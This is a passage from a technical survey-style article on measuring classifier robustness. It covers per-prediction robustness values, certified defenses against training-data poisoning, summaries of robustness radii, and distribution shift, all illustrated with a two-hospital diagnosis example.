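The left side belongs to the rival class c. It grows with ε, so a binary search finds the solution. If there are several rivals, the smallest solution counts. Suppose the 0.06 came from 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 and the 0.02 from 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2. Then t is 0.113 and the local value is 0.101. If the 0.006 came from 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.1 and the 0.0002 from 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02, the local value is 0.075. Rarity matters much less here than under global contamination. However, every distribution in this neighbourhood is a naive Bayes model, so the local value covers errors in the estimated probabilities but not a wrong independence assumption.

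Lassance and De Bock measure similarity by odds. Let L be the factor by which another distribution multiplies the learned probability of a given combination of class and features. Their distance, which they take from constant-odds-ratio models in imprecise probability, is

d = 1 − (smallest L) / (largest L)

At distance d, the odds between any two outcomes can fall to 1 − d times their learned value, and no further. The patient's odds of p₁/p₂ therefore stay above 1 as long as d is below 1 − p₂/p₁. At exactly that distance, one can construct a distribution that produces a tie. It multiplies the probability of everyone in the predicted class by one constant and the probability of everyone in the rival class by a larger one, with p₁/p₂ as the ratio between the constants. The robustness value is therefore

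r = 1 − p₂/p₁

The distribution that changes the prediction alters only how common the two classes are. The ratio p₂/p₁ is the same for joint probabilities and for class probabilities given the features, because the probability of the features cancels. The measure therefore also works for discriminative classifiers and continuous features.

The three measures give the two cases quite different treatment:

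| Measure | p₁ = 0.06, p₂ = 0.02 | p₁ = 0.006, p₂ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Global contamination | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Local contamination, with the factors above | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Constant odds ratio | 0.667 | 0.967 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because each measure has its own scale. The odds-ratio measure ranks the rarer case far above the common one, while both forms of contamination rank it below the common one. A robustness value is therefore incomplete unless its neighbourhood is stated, just as a robustness radius is incomplete without its distance.

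### The two patients change places

In the hospital example, the odds of illness are e^(2x) at A and e^(8x) at B. The patient at A with x = 1.0 has an odds-ratio value of 1 − e^(−2) = 0.865, and the patient at B with x = 0.5 has 1 − e^(−4) = 0.982. The patient at A has the larger robustness radius, however, so the diagnosis at A withstands a larger error in the score but a smaller error in the model than the diagnosis at B.

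This happens because the overlap is smaller at B, so the probability of illness climbs steeply as the score rises past zero. A patient close to the cut-off can therefore have very high odds of illness. A score of 0.25 at B gives the same odds as a score of 1.0 at A. The two measures always rank patients within one hospital in the same order, so they conflict only when one compares patients across hospitals.

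The distribution that breaks each diagnosis is one in which fewer patients are ill. If the rest of the model is right, the diagnosis at A holds until the share of ill patients drops from 50% to 12%, and the diagnosis at B holds until it drops to 1.8%. A doctor who suspects that the program comes from a hospital with far more sick people should therefore worry more about the patient at A, but one who distrusts the laboratory should worry more about the patient at B.

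### Does a high value mean a correct prediction?

Researchers who use these values want to identify the predictions that are likely to be wrong. Uncertainty quantification has the same aim. It distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the true distribution were known, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing it.

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock compared the global and local robustness values with six uncertainty measures on 14 public datasets. Three use the class probabilities directly: the top probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. The other three combine the probabilities from ten versions of the classifier, each retrained on a random resample of the training data.

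They judged each measure by its accuracy-rejection curve. To draw the curve, one rejects test cases in order from least to most reliable according to the measure, and records the accuracy on those that remain. The average accuracy over all rejection rates summarises the curve. For example, if two of ten predictions are wrong, a measure that ranks the two errors as least reliable averages 0.97, and one that ranks them as most reliable averages 0.51.

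With naive Bayes classifiers, the local value was the best of the eight measures on 6 datasets, and no single uncertainty measure was best on more than 3. With generative forests, which average many decision trees into one joint distribution, the local value was best on 7. One of the larger gaps was on a dataset about which students pass mathematics, where the local value averaged 0.962 and the best uncertainty measure 0.938. The researchers then trained naive Bayes models on only 50 cases and replaced each feature value in the training data by a wrong one with probability 0.2. With these models, the local value was best on 9 datasets.

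Counting wins favours the local measure because the six uncertainty measures split their wins. In the standard naive Bayes test, at least one uncertainty measure beat the local measure on eight of the 14 datasets. Still, a user who must choose one measure before seeing the data has reason to choose the local one, particularly when training data are scarce or come from a different source.

The global value did much worse. For naive Bayes on SPECT, a set of heart scans with 22 features, it averaged 0.574, while the best uncertainty measure reached 0.951. On census data about income, it averaged 0.747 against 0.920. A likely cause is that it depends on how common the features are, so it can keep frequent but ambiguous cases and reject rare but obvious ones. Having many features does not by itself make it perform badly, since it scored 0.938 and 0.944 on two student datasets with 29 features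 each.

The global value had looked better in Detavernier and De Bock's first experiments, which used artificial data with three classes and only 72 possible feature combinations. For each setting, they drew 100 training sets of 25, 50 or 100 cases from a population mixed with up to 40% of a random distribution. Both robustness values held up better than the uncertainty measures as the data got scarcer and the shift stronger, and the global value did best when both problems were severe. Real datasets with few cases for many of their feature combinations are evidently a harder test.

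### Combining measures and changing the neighbourhood

Some predictions have low robustness but little apparent uncertainty, or the reverse, so Detavernier and De Bock tried combining the two measures. They rank the cases by each measure, then sort them by a weighted average of the two ranks, choosing the weight on the training data. Putting all the weight on one measure reproduces that measure's ranking.

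In the March 2026 tests with naive Bayes, combining aleatoric uncertainty with the global value did better than using either alone on 8 of 14 datasets, though the gain was under one percentage point on seven of those eight. The global value did poorly on its own, but a ranking that is poor overall can still contain information that another lacks.

With generative forests, when Detavernier and De Bock paired total uncertainty with the local value, the chosen weight was exactly 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 datasets, so the "hybrid" was just one of the two measures. On three of those 12, it was the worse one. They acknowledge that such extreme weights may be a sign of overfitting.

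Detavernier and De Bock's September 2026 paper keeps the local approach but changes the shape of the neighbourhoods. Besides ε-contamination, it considers neighbourhoods based on total variation and on the chi-squared divergence. Total variation allows the probability of any event to change by at most δ. Chi-squared keeps the sum of the squared changes, each divided by the original probability, below δ. At δ = 0.05, a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.060 under contamination or total variation, but only to 0.032 under chi-squared. A probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.525 under contamination, 0.55 under total variation and 0.612 under chi-squared. Using chi-squared therefore assumes that the model makes smaller absolute errors about rare events than about common ones.

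Across 11 datasets, chi-squared had the best average for naive Bayes (0.884) and total variation had the best for generative forests (0.880), compared with 0.882 and 0.877 for the leading uncertainty measures. The ranking also depended on how many cases were rejected. With generative forests and 90% of cases rejected, accuracy on the rest was 91.7% using epistemic uncertainty and 90.5% using total variation. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, which is reasonable given such small margins. They instead stress the practical advantage that the robustness values need only the trained model, whereas the stronger uncertainty measures require retraining it many times.

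### Is this confidence under another name?

A sceptic can object that 1 − p₂/p₁ is merely the classifier's confidence, rewritten. With two classes the objection is correct as far as rankings go. Since p₂ = 1 − p₁ when both are class probabilities, the value becomes

r = 2 − 1/p₁

The odds-ratio value rises with the top probability, p₁, so both rank any set of patients in the same order and have identical accuracy-rejection curves. In the two hospitals, a doctor could have computed the value from the probabilities 0.88 and 0.98 alone.

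With more than two classes, the measures can disagree. Suppose one patient's class probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while another patient has 0.4 for the predicted disease and 0.06 for each of ten others. The first patient has the higher top probability and the larger gap between the top two, 0.4 against 0.34. But the second patient has the higher odds-ratio value, 0.85 against 0.667, because each alternative is less probable relative to the predicted disease. This may not make the second diagnosis more trustworthy, since it is wrong 60% of the time if the probabilities are accurate.

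The objection does not apply to the local value, which uses the internal structure of the model. For generative forests on the mathematics students data, which has two classes (pass and fail), the local value averaged 0.962, while the top probability averaged 0.777. The odds-ratio value would have scored the same 0.777. The local value beat the top probability for these forests on nine of the ten two-class datasets in the March 2026 comparison, so it would have beaten the odds-ratio value on those nine too.

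Lassance and De Bock found the opposite. In their experiments on datasets with mostly continuous features, the odds-ratio value ordered the predictions of generative forests better than the local value did. They suggested that the earlier, conflicting results might hold only for naive Bayes or only for discrete features. The March 2026 results rule out the first explanation because they include generative forests, but the second is still open.

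Detavernier and De Bock reply to the general charge by distinguishing how much uncertainty there is from how much there can be before the prediction changes. They accept that one formula can be read either way, and they consider this a strength in a measure.

The second reading does guarantee that the prediction is the one an ideal classifier would make, provided the true distribution lies closer to the learned one than r. This condition can be very hard to satisfy, because the odds-ratio distance depends on errors about every patient, not only the one in question. Suppose the program has learned that ill patients at A have an average score of 1.00, and the true average is 1.01. At extremely high or low scores, the ratio between the true and learned bell curves grows without limit or shrinks towards zero, so the distance is 1. No patient's robustness value reaches 1, so the guarantee covers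 nobody, although the error would hardly change any diagnosis. If scores could only lie between −5 and 5, the distance would be about 0.1 and the guarantee would cover most patients. Even then, a guaranteed prediction can be wrong, because the ideal classifier also makes errors. The healthy patient at A with a score of 2.5 is misdiagnosed despite a robustness value of 0.993.

Overconfidence is the more practical danger. If a program reports 0.99 where the true probability is 0.6, the odds-ratio value is 0.99 when it should be 0.33. Lassance and De Bock warn that their measure may favour such predictions, and advise checking the model's overall performance and calibrating it first. Calibration adjusts the reported probabilities so that, for instance, about 80% of cases given an 80% probability of illness are ill. This corrects the size of the value, but a calibration that only stretches or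 compresses the probability scale keeps patients with the same predicted class in the same order, so with two classes it may do little to separate wrong diagnoses from right ones.

The September 2026 data contain a clear case of overconfidence. When Detavernier and De Bock kept the 90% of generative-forest predictions with the highest top probabilities, about 84% were correct. When they kept only the top 10%, accuracy fell to about 81%. When they selected predictions by the local total-variation value instead, the same reduction raised accuracy from 84.0% to 90.5%.

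Lassance and De Bock also use the odds-ratio value to choose between classifiers case by case. They take the two models that did best on held-out data and use the second-best model's prediction only when its value exceeds the best model's by a factor learned from the same data. One version of this rule was more accurate than always using the best model on 11 of 15 datasets, and on 12 of 15 after they corrupted 5% of the labels used for training and model selection. Without the corruption, its accuracy gain never exceeded 0.2 percentage points.

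### Changing the training data

A neighbourhood around the learned distribution represents bad training data indirectly. A more direct method is to find how many training records would have to change before a retrained classifier gave this patient a different diagnosis. Detavernier and De Bock left this method for future work, but researchers who study data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, had already developed it.

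In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into many separate parts, train one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this yields a certificate because each record can influence only a bounded number of votes. Suppose 35 of 50 classifiers vote "ill" and 15 vote "healthy". Inserting or deleting one training record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker must change ten votes to force a tie, so the diagnosis is certain to survive nine insertions or deletions. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in a collection of handwritten digits against more than 500 inserted images, and at least half of those in a collection of small colour photographs against nine. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee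 applies to the voting ensemble and not to a single classifier trained on all the data.

The calculation assumes that one bad record is always enough to change a vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for attackers who change only labels. It computes how many label changes it would take to switch the vote of each part's classifier, then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the majority. If each of the 35 classifiers in the example needed three changed labels to switch its vote, a tie would take 30 changes, so the diagnosis would stay the same with up to 29.

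In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look, without using an ensemble, for the smallest number of training labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and also give one test case a chosen class. In a collection of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to change a prediction from 0 to 4. They suggest that someone who receives an unwelcome decision could inspect such labels and contest the decision if any are wrong.

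Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so their program computes lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, it splits the training set, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. The sum can't exceed the exact number, because a classifier that works for the whole set also works for each part. For an upper limit, it is enough to take any classifier that gives the case the chosen class and count the original labels it contradicts. The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, though the hospital's actual training procedure might never produce it.

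By this count, the prediction for the patient at hospital A is again the more robust of the two. Suppose the program learned from 1,000 patients at each hospital and may set a separate cut-off for each hospital. The present cut-offs already contradict about 181 of the 2,000 labels because the groups overlap. To change the diagnosis of the patient at A, the program must raise A's cut-off to 1.0, which contradicts about 103 more labels. For the patient at B, raising the cut-off to 0.5 is enough, and that contradicts only about 57 more because few patients there have scores near the middle.

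## How do results for single predictions add up to a claim about the whole classifier?

The measures described so far give one number per prediction. A hospital comparing two programs therefore has thousands of numbers for each and needs a way to summarise them. Researchers use several summaries, which can rank the two programs in opposite orders.

### Different summaries of the same radii

The most common summary is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a classifier gets right under every allowed change of size at most ε. A case counts toward it if the original prediction is correct and has a radius above ε. With ε = 0.5, an ill patient at hospital A counts if her score is above 0.5, which has a probability of Φ(0.5) = 0.692. At B, 0.5 is one standard deviation below the mean for ill patients, so the probability is Φ(1) = 0.841. Healthy patients have the same figures, so robust accuracy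 is 0.692 at A, 0.841 at B and 0.766 overall, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 0.909. The calculation assumes that each patient's true class stays the same when her score changes, as it would with a laboratory error.

One can also average the radii. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, count the radius of a wrong prediction as zero. With this convention, the mean radius equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε. The mean radius is 1.08 at A and 1.00 at B, so A now looks slightly more robust. Scores vary more at A, so it has more patients close to the cut-off but also more very far from it. The robust-accuracy curves cross at ε = 1, where both hospitals have a robust accuracy of 0.5. At ε = 1.5, A has 0.309 and B has 0.159.

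Bastani and colleagues proposed two further summaries. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a radius of at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs alone:

φ(ε) = Pr[ρ ≤ ε]

μ(ε) = E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε]

Here ρ is the radius of a randomly drawn input. Severity leaves out the larger radii because, once a prediction withstands ε, Bastani and colleagues do not care how much more it withstands. At ε = 0.5, the frequency is 24% at A and 16% at B, and the severity is 0.25 at A and 0.29 at B. A smaller severity μ is worse, so A does worse on both. But neither formula uses the true class. At A, 76% of diagnoses withstand a change of 0.5, but these include wrong diagnoses for 6.7% of patients, so robust accuracy is only 69%.

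Bastani and colleagues usually consider frequency more important than severity, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats their advice to use severity to compare classifiers with similar frequencies. However, papers define severity differently. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) credits the term to Bastani and colleagues but defines it as the average radius over all inputs, without a threshold. By that definition A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.01, which reverses the order of the hospitals.

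Two short lists of radii make the disagreement plainer. Suppose programs P and Q each classify the same five patients correctly.

| | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Radii | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| Mean radius | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

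A hospital whose laboratory errors never exceed 0.3 should choose P, and one with errors of up to 1.0 should choose Q. A published robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 would not help either hospital choose.

In image classification, researchers have largely settled on a few standard limits for the size of a change. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the RobustBench leaderboard allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. In 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks this leaderboard, listed robust accuracies of 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1% for three networks. The newest dates from 2023, so networks missing from the list may do better.

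These figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the networks' true robust accuracy on the test images. RobustBench mostly evaluates this empirical kind of robustness and invites submissions of better attacks.

An attack is especially misleading as a test when developers have also trained against it. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples from one attack. The network seemed more robust when they tested it with that attack, but their own more accurate method showed no improvement.

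### Reporting the whole distribution

Bosman and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one ε is not enough. Someone has to choose ε in advance and may not know enough to choose it well. Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much change each input tolerates, so two networks with the same robust accuracy can have very different margins beyond ε. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of radii, which gives the robust accuracy at any ε.

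They computed these distributions for 12 networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and excluding any that a network misclassified. For each image they ran a binary search over 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399. A complete verifier tested two values at a time, so that a result for one could end the run for the other early. On the training images, this took about 12 runs and 1 hour 52 minutes per image on average, compared with 2 hours 43 minutes when testing one value at a time. When runs failed, they recorded the largest ε at which robustness had been proved, which may understate the radius. Failures affected the result in 61 of 2,301 cases.

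The choice of ε changed which of two real networks had the higher robust accuracy. At ε = 0.012, a value that other researchers often use, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and the other had 93%. At 0.04, the first had 49% and the second 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms form a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues consider this significant because, if the radii do follow one, two numbers describe a network's robustness at every ε, and developers could estimate that robustness for new images without verifying large numbers of them.

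However, this evidence is weaker than it sounds. With about 100 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used rejects a proposed curve only if it misstates the share of radii below some value by roughly 14 percentage points or more. The test could easily miss an error of nearly that size among the smallest radii, which matter most for safety. A log-normal curve has almost no probability near zero, whereas 4.8% of the patients at A have a radius below 0.1. Their finding that radii on training and test images did not differ significantly is also weak evidence, because a comparison of two samples of 100 needs a gap of about 19 points to reach significance.

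Bosman and colleagues also compared each image's radius across different networks. The rank correlation between two networks' radii averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and for one pair of networks it was only 0.13 on test images. A prediction's fragility therefore depends a good deal on the network as well as the image. A hospital that replaces its program may change which patients have fragile diagnoses, even if the old and new programs have identical distributions of radii.

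They then tested adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. In the fully connected networks for digits and traffic signs, it increased the radii across the whole distribution, not only for the most fragile images. Ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to about 60% in one traffic-sign network, but rose from 76% to 91% in one digit network with one of the two training methods.

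The results were less clear for convolutional digit networks, a type designed for images, and only one of the adversarially trained versions improved markedly. The verifier's limits may partly explain this. For another of these versions, 98% of test images had unresolved runs, and the average gap between the largest ε with a proof of robustness and the smallest ε with a known adversarial example was 0.037, which is wide enough that a real improvement could go unnoticed.

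### Classes and difficult cases

An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. The two hospitals differ by 15 percentage points at ε = 0.5, and classes can differ too. Suppose A lowers its cut-off to −0.5 to miss fewer ill patients. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is then 84% for ill patients and 50% for healthy ones. The average, 67%, is close to the original 69% and does not show this gap. Ordinary accuracy differs less, at 93% for ill patients and 69% for healthy ones. Reporting the lowest robust accuracy for any group would reveal the problem, as worst-group accuracy does for ordinary errors.

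Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, define robustness separately for each class and, if necessary, for each pair of classes. For example, a network's designers may accept a small change to an image that switches its classification from dog to cat, but not one that switches it from dog to truck.

Cases within a class also differ in difficulty. Giraudon and colleagues point out that a test set with many borderline cases gives a low mean radius even for an excellent classifier. They want a score that does not depend on which cases are in the test set, so they divide each radius by the log-odds of the true class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives that class. The log-odds are large for easy cases.

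Giraudon and colleagues prove that, for two-class logistic regression, the ratio is the same for every correctly classified case. At A, a correct diagnosis has log-odds equal to twice its radius, so the ratio is always 1/2. At B it is always 1/8. Averaging over all patients, counting wrong diagnoses as zero, gives 0.42 at A and 0.12 at B. A clinic that sees mostly borderline patients would get the same ratio as one that sees mostly obvious cases, which is what Giraudon and colleagues wanted.

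However, the score also depends on how confident the program is. If the program at A reported odds of e^(4x) instead of e^(2x), its predictions and radii would stay the same but its score would halve. So a developer could raise the score by making the reported probabilities less extreme. The large gap between A and B arises in the same way, because the program is correctly more confident about a given score at B.

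Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from the results of many classifiers. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from right and wrong answers, and treat cases as the questions and classifiers as the students. They then group the cases by difficulty, add random noise to their features and measure how well each classifier's predictions before and after the noise agree within each group. This shows whether a classifier is unstable even on easy cases.

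### Can every prediction be robust?

If inputs vary continuously, a classifier that predicts more than one class cannot make every possible prediction robust for a fixed ε, however small. Researchers who verify neural networks call robustness of every possible prediction global robustness, although some use the term for results on a finite test set.

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on five numbers. The values 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. The classifier gets all five right and switches class at 0.69459459. Someone who checked only the training data would find every prediction robust for any ε below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switching point. But for an input at the switching point, an arbitrarily small decrease changes the predicted class.

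Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that, for any number of features, not every input can be robust if the classifier assigns at least two classes and the input space is connected. Connected means that a continuous path of possible inputs joins any two inputs. Suppose that every input keeps its class under all changes smaller than ε, and take two inputs a and b with different classes. We can choose a finite number of points along the path, starting at a and ending at b, with each less than ε from the next. Each point must then have the same class as the next, so a and b must have the same class, which contradicts the assumption that their classes differ.

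In the hospital example, eight steps of 0.25 lead from a score of −1 to a score of 1. The program predicts "healthy" at 0 and "ill" at 0.25, so the prediction at 0 is not robust for ε = 0.3. A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. The proof does not depend on how accurate the classifier is or how its developers trained it, so better training cannot remove the problem.

It can make fragile inputs rare, though, because the proof shows only that some exist. Across the two hospitals, 3.5% of patients have a radius of at most 0.1, and 0.35% have a radius of at most 0.01.

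Izza and Marques-Silva searched for such inputs in five neural networks by using a verifier to look for any two inputs within ε of each other that have different predicted classes. For three networks, the verifier found a pair in under a minute, even at ε = 0.001. For the other two, which were convolutional, it timed out after an hour at ε = 0.1, the only value they tried.

They conclude from this that any finding that a network is robust on sampled inputs is "necessarily incorrect". That is right if the finding is meant to cover every input, but it does not affect a proof about one prediction. The patient with a score of 1.0 keeps her radius of 1.0 whatever happens to a patient with a score of zero. Their criticism of certification is also too broad, because the definition they take from Cohen and colleagues requires a guarantee within "some set" around each input, and the size of that set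 can vary between inputs.

Hornischer distinguishes three notions of robustness, and this difference in size separates the first two. Uniform robustness uses one ε for all inputs, so the chain argument applies. Non-uniform robustness is very weak, since it requires only that each input has some radius above zero. If a network's output varies continuously with the image, and it reports a stop sign whenever that output exceeds 0.9, then every "stop sign" prediction has a positive radius, however badly the network was trained. In the hospital example, every "ill" prediction has a positive radius because the program requires a score above zero. Not every "healthy" prediction does, because a score of exactly zero counts as healthy and has no margin.

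Hornischer's third notion is probabilistic. A prediction counts as robust if random noise leaves its class unchanged with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. If the laboratory errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a diagnosis is robust when the score is more than 0.26 from zero, and about one patient in ten gets a diagnosis that is not robust. Hornischer finds this notion the most promising of the three, and shows that under it a classifier with more than one class can be robust whenever it predicts a particular class. But with the hospital's continuous scores and this threshold, diagnoses for patients close to the cut-off are still not robust.

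### Ways to weaken the claim

Izza and Marques-Silva describe a 2021 proposal by Leino and colleagues to let the classifier abstain when it cannot guarantee that its prediction is robust. For ε = 0.5, the hospital program would abstain on scores from −0.5 to 0.5. No change of up to 0.5 could then turn a diagnosis of "ill" into "healthy", although a tiny change could still turn a diagnosis into an abstention. The program would abstain for 20% of patients, which equals the adversarial frequency. Its accuracy on the rest would be 0.957, up from 0.909.

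Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only where the network is confident. They measure confidence by how far the predicted class's score exceeds the next highest score. A network is δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed change can alter a prediction of that class made with a confidence of at least δ. Their verifier looks for the smallest δ for which this holds.

A single confidence bound can exclude many robust predictions if confidence is not closely related to the radius. Suppose the hospital program's confidence is the log-odds of its diagnosis. To withstand a change of 0.5, a diagnosis needs log-odds above 1 at hospital A but above 4 at hospital B. One bound for the whole program must therefore be about 4. Only 16% of the diagnoses at A reach that bound, although 76% withstand the change. Separate bounds for the two hospitals would avoid this problem.

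The bound also has to cover images of meaningless noise that no user will ever submit, which may push it higher than real images require. Hornischer's proof already covers only realistic inputs, but this restriction helps only if those inputs form separate clusters. If no patient had a score between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, no realistic change smaller than 1 could alter a diagnosis, but patients in the two hospitals do have scores near zero. Images of different objects may be better separated, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that there is generally no formal description of meaningful images that a verifier could use.

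### What a test score implies for the next patient

Most published figures are the share of cases in a test set that have robust predictions. For new cases, they provide only a probability, not a guarantee that covers every possible input. Suppose the hospitals test the program on 1,000 randomly chosen patients and find a robust accuracy of 76.6% at ε = 0.5, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the next patient comes from the same population, there is about a 77% chance that her diagnosis will be correct and withstand every change of up to 0.5.

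The 77% estimate applies only before anyone knows her score. If her score turns out to be 0.3, her diagnosis does not withstand a change of 0.5. If she is at A and her score is 1.0, her diagnosis certainly withstands that change, and the chance that it is correct is 88%.

If a classifier's predictions are robust on all of 100 randomly chosen cases, they could still be fragile on up to about 3% of the population, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who can choose the case will look for the fragile ones.

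Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen show how badly sampling can miss the worst case. For a network that classifies digits, they looked for the confidence level above which blackening a small square at the centre of an image can't change the prediction from 2 to 3. Their verifier found the exact threshold within three hours. Estimates from sampled images were only a third as high, so anyone relying on them would have trusted predictions that the black square could change.

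Under some conditions, nearly every input lies close to an error, even if ordinary errors are rare. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derive this from concentration of measure, a property of some spaces in which most points lie close to any region that contains at least half of the probability. If we expand the region where the classifier is wrong until it contains half of the probability, a modest further expansion covers almost every input. The argument uses the error-region definition of an adversarial example.

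The normal distribution gives concrete numbers. Suppose an input has n independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is wrong with probability p. Of all regions with probability p, the one that grows most slowly when expanded has a flat boundary. The share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance b of an error is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + b)

With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. With 10,000 features, a distance of 4.65 is less than 5% of the distance between a typical input and the average input, which is about 100. On a single score, a change of 4.65 standard deviations would be enormous. Better ordinary accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the distance within which at least half of all inputs are sure to have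 an error from 2.33 to 4.75.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the result to many other distributions. For example, if the n features are independent, changing a number of them proportional to √n is enough to reach an error from most inputs. But pixels in a photograph and measurements in a medical record are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated in this way.

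## What does robustness to distribution shift measure?

The figures in the previous section describe one fixed population of patients. But when a hospital buys new instruments or takes in patients from new districts, a program's accuracy can change even though the program stays the same.

Suppose hospital B closes some wards, so that 90% of the patients now come from A. Overall accuracy falls from 0.909 to 0.9 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.977 = 0.855. Each patient's prediction, robustness radius and odds-ratio value stay the same. Even an ideal classifier would lose these five percentage points, because the scores of ill and healthy patients overlap more at A.

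Now suppose that the mix stays even but A's instrument starts to read 0.5 too high. Every patient at A whose correct score is between −0.5 and 0 now gets the diagnosis "ill" instead of "healthy". That is 12.1% of the patients there, but accuracy falls only from 0.841 to 0.812. Of every 1,000 patients at A, the program now misdiagnoses 75 healthy ones whom it used to diagnose correctly, but it also catches 46 ill ones whom it used to miss. A manager who watched only the accuracy would not see that the share of healthy patients with a false alarm had nearly doubled, from 16% to 31%.

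When the same patients are measured twice and their true classes stay the same, accuracy cannot change by more than the share of predictions that flip. This limit does not apply when the two groups contain different patients. Robustness to distribution shift is therefore a property of a classifier and two populations, and the stability of individual predictions alone is not enough to determine it.

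### Covariate, label and concept shift

A population is a joint distribution of features x and classes y. One can write it as p(x) × p(y|x) or as p(y) × p(x|y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets the definitions side by side:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- In label shift, also called prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
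- In concept shift, either p(x) stays the same while p(y|x) changes, or p(y) stays the same while p(x|y) changes.

The change of mix is a covariate shift, since a given score at a given hospital still means the same probability of illness. The faulty instrument causes a concept shift. A recorded score of 0.3 at A used to mean a 65% probability of illness and now means 40%. (The change of mix also fits the second form of concept shift, because half of the patients are still ill but their features have a different distribution. The categories overlap.)

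After a label shift, a program can keep the same accuracy even though it no longer suits its population. Suppose the share of ill patients at A drops from 50% to 10%. Accuracy stays at 0.841, because the program misclassifies the same proportion of ill and healthy patients. However, only 37% of the patients it classifies as ill are now ill, compared with 84% before, and moving the cut-off from zero to 1.1 would raise accuracy to 0.930.

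*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that covariate shift requires the same class probabilities at every point in both populations, not just the same decision boundary, as people often assume. Hospitals A and B have the same best cut-off, but the same score means a different probability of illness at each. Moving a program from B to A is therefore not a covariate shift if the program's inputs don't identify the hospital.

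The kind of shift also depends on which features the program receives. If it did not receive the hospital's name, the change of mix would lower the probability of illness at a score of 0.5 from 0.86 to 0.76, so the shift would no longer be a covariate shift.

Researchers also classify shifts by their origin. A synthetic shift modifies existing test cases, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to photographs. A natural shift uses unmodified cases from a different source, such as photographs that other people took in other places. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, precisely defined and applicable to any image. Nobody can specify exactly what a natural shift changes, but most shifts that occur when a program is in use are natural.

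### Three measures that disagree

Let acc₁ be a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy after the shift. One can report acc₂ itself, or the drop, acc₁ − acc₂. The third measure, effective robustness, comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

The baseline β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁. A classifier with ρ = 0 matches this baseline, but it may still lose accuracy under the shift.

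Taori and colleagues motivate their measure with one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% (R in the table) and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76% (S). The example also includes a weaker classifier, T, and a simple baseline in which the shift halves the odds of a correct answer.

| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% | 45% |
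| Drop, in points | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Baseline | 66.7% | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Effective robustness, in points | +8.3 | −5.8 | +2.1 |

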